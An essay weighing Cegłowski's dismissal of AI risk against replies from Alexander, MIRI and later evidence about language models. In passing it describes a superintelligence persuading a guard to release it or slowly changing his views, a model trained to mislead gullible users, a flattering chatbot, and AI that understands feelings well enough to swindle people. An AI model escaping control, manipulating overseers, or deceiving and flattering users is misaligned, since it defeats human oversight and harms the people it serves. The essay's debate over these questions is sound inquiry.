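In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) makes this point to effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible and many of whom worry about AI. He asks them to imagine a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and that there will be heaven on earth if we are ready and we will all die if we are not. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form. He gives such arguments almost no weight because every past claim of this form has been wrong.

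The past record for AI warnings depends on which earlier claims we compare them with. To use invented numbers, suppose 200 prophets have announced the arrival of a god, and none has come. A common rule of thumb is to add one success and one failure to the record, which gives the next prophet a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5 percent. But readers of the post replied that an AI warning also resembles warnings about new weapons, epidemics and foreign invaders, some of which were correct. If 10 of 200 such warnings had come true, the same rule would give 11 in 202, or about 5 percent. Like the prophecies, AI warnings come with a promise of paradise, but they concern machines that companies are building.

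### Epistemic learned helplessness

Cegłowski supports the outside view with *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by Scott Alexander, who later wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were just as convincing but whose theories contradicted each other.

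Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a brilliant argument that the professors are wrong, he will admit he can't answer it but won't change his mind. Under this policy, called epistemic learned helplessness, being unable to refute an argument is not enough reason to act on it.

The policy can be rational. Suppose someone thinks a strange theory has a 1 percent chance of being true, then hears an argument for it that he can't fault. If he would hear such an argument for 90 percent of true theories and 90 percent of false ones, he has learned nothing and should stay at 1 percent. If the figure for false theories were only 30 percent, he should move to about 3 percent, and in either case he would be wrong to feel completely convinced.

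Such a policy would be useful against a superintelligence, whose false arguments might be as hard to refute as its true ones. A guard who has decided that no argument will make him let the AI out doesn't need to win the debate. The policy would protect him less from an AI that befriended him and changed his opinions gradually, without saying anything strange. It also relies on the people he defers to, and the AI may have persuaded them already.

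The main drawback of this caution is that it preserves errors that are already respectable. A nineteenth-century doctor who followed it would have ignored the first arguments that doctors should wash their hands. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He thinks people who never learn this caution are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and make others take the possibility seriously.

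Alexander also guesses that engineers are common among terrorists because clever people have rarely been misled by arguments too advanced for them to judge. But the evidence on conspiracy theories suggests that people who reason well are, if anything, harder to fool.

Deferring to experts on AI is difficult because they disagree. Even when Cegłowski gave his talk, the outside view did not clearly favour him. The research institute MIRI replied to the talk by citing prominent AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as evidence that concern about AI looked respectable enough from outside.

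### Looking in the closet

MIRI's reply agrees that we should be more doubtful of an idea if the people promoting it look like cranks. But it argues that their appearance should matter much less once we have heard their arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without studying their aircraft, would have lost money.

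He also gives the example of Norman Borlaug, whose improved crops are sometimes credited with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, anyone taking the outside view would have ignored him, since almost nobody who says such a thing is right. MIRI objects that outside-view arguments make it too easy to dismiss unusual claims that are true. People claim that both religion and medicine can heal the sick, and we have to look at the arguments and results to know what each can do.

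Yudkowsky gave Horgan a similar answer when Horgan called the Singularity, a predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence, an escapist fantasy. He said Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will want to escape from reality whether or not an AI can keep improving itself, so their existence is very weak evidence about what an AI can do. A sensible person would open the closet to check for goblins rather than rule them out because only children believe in them.

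Explaining a religious belief doesn't refute it, for the same reason. But this reason doesn't fully answer Cegłowski, because the person in his story examined the visitors' arguments and found nothing wrong. MIRI's advice works only for someone who can tell a good argument from one that merely seems good, and Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests that many of us can't do this outside our own fields. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, either, so we can only test smaller, related claims, such as claims about how well existing models persuade people.

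### The attractions of dismissal

People can have bad reasons for dismissing the danger too. It is comforting to think that nothing terrible will happen. A programmer whose salary depends on AI would rather believe that his work is harmless, and mocking people who fear AI helps someone get on with friends who mock them too. Stanovich's experiments found myside bias at every level of intelligence, so we should expect it among clever people on both sides.

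Cegłowski's talk uses a persuasive technique that works whether or not his conclusion is true. He retells Bostrom's argument as a story about a robot comedian that keeps making itself funnier until humanity dies laughing. He says openly that he wants to "vaccinate" his audience against the argument, as McGuire did in his experiments by exposing people to weak versions of strong arguments. Listeners who leave the talk unimpressed by Bostrom may have good reasons, or they may be unimpressed only because they heard a weak version of his argument first.

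Confident dismissals have sometimes been badly wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine", and nine years later a team in Chicago had a working reactor. Neither his mistake nor the failure of past prophecies shows whether AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks he is too easily persuaded by arguments for the danger should be just as wary of a witty talk that dismisses it.

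### What later AI has tested

We can now check some of Cegłowski's 2016 claims about how AI would develop. He said that AI was succeeding because developers were training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, which was a good description of how language models would arise. But he also thought the only way to improve such a system was to retrain it on more data. Since then, as Kraishan notes, developers have made models better at mathematics and coding by having them reason for longer before they answer.

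AI also helps improve AI, for example by scoring another model's replies during training. This does not show that the runaway improvement Cegłowski doubted will occur, because that would require each improvement to make a larger one possible.

Cegłowski expected an AI to need a long childhood, perhaps decades, of learning by dealing with people at human speed. Language models instead learned mostly from text that people had already written. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested answered between 82 and 95 percent of questions correctly across 39 subjects before anyone challenged them. Cegłowski may still be right about some social skills, because some results, such as whether a convert stays for ten years, take years to observe.

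He also complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment", like string theory. Researchers can now test many of the smaller questions. They have measured how well models persuade people, and have trained a model that learned to mislead gullible users. They still have to guess how far those results apply to a much more capable system.

Cegłowski also argued that we can't even build a secure webcam, so we could hardly give an AI exactly the right values. OpenAI's accidental release of a flattering chatbot supports his point, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI. MIRI replied that developers should design systems that remain safe even when they contain mistakes.

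MIRI's reply also claims that it would be easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it, which now looks doubtful. Its author said that giving up this belief, or any one of several others he listed, would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments. Language models learned from text full of people describing how they felt, so their developers got an understanding of human feelings along with the other abilities. But a system can understand an emotion without caring about the person who has it, and that understanding is enough to swindle people.
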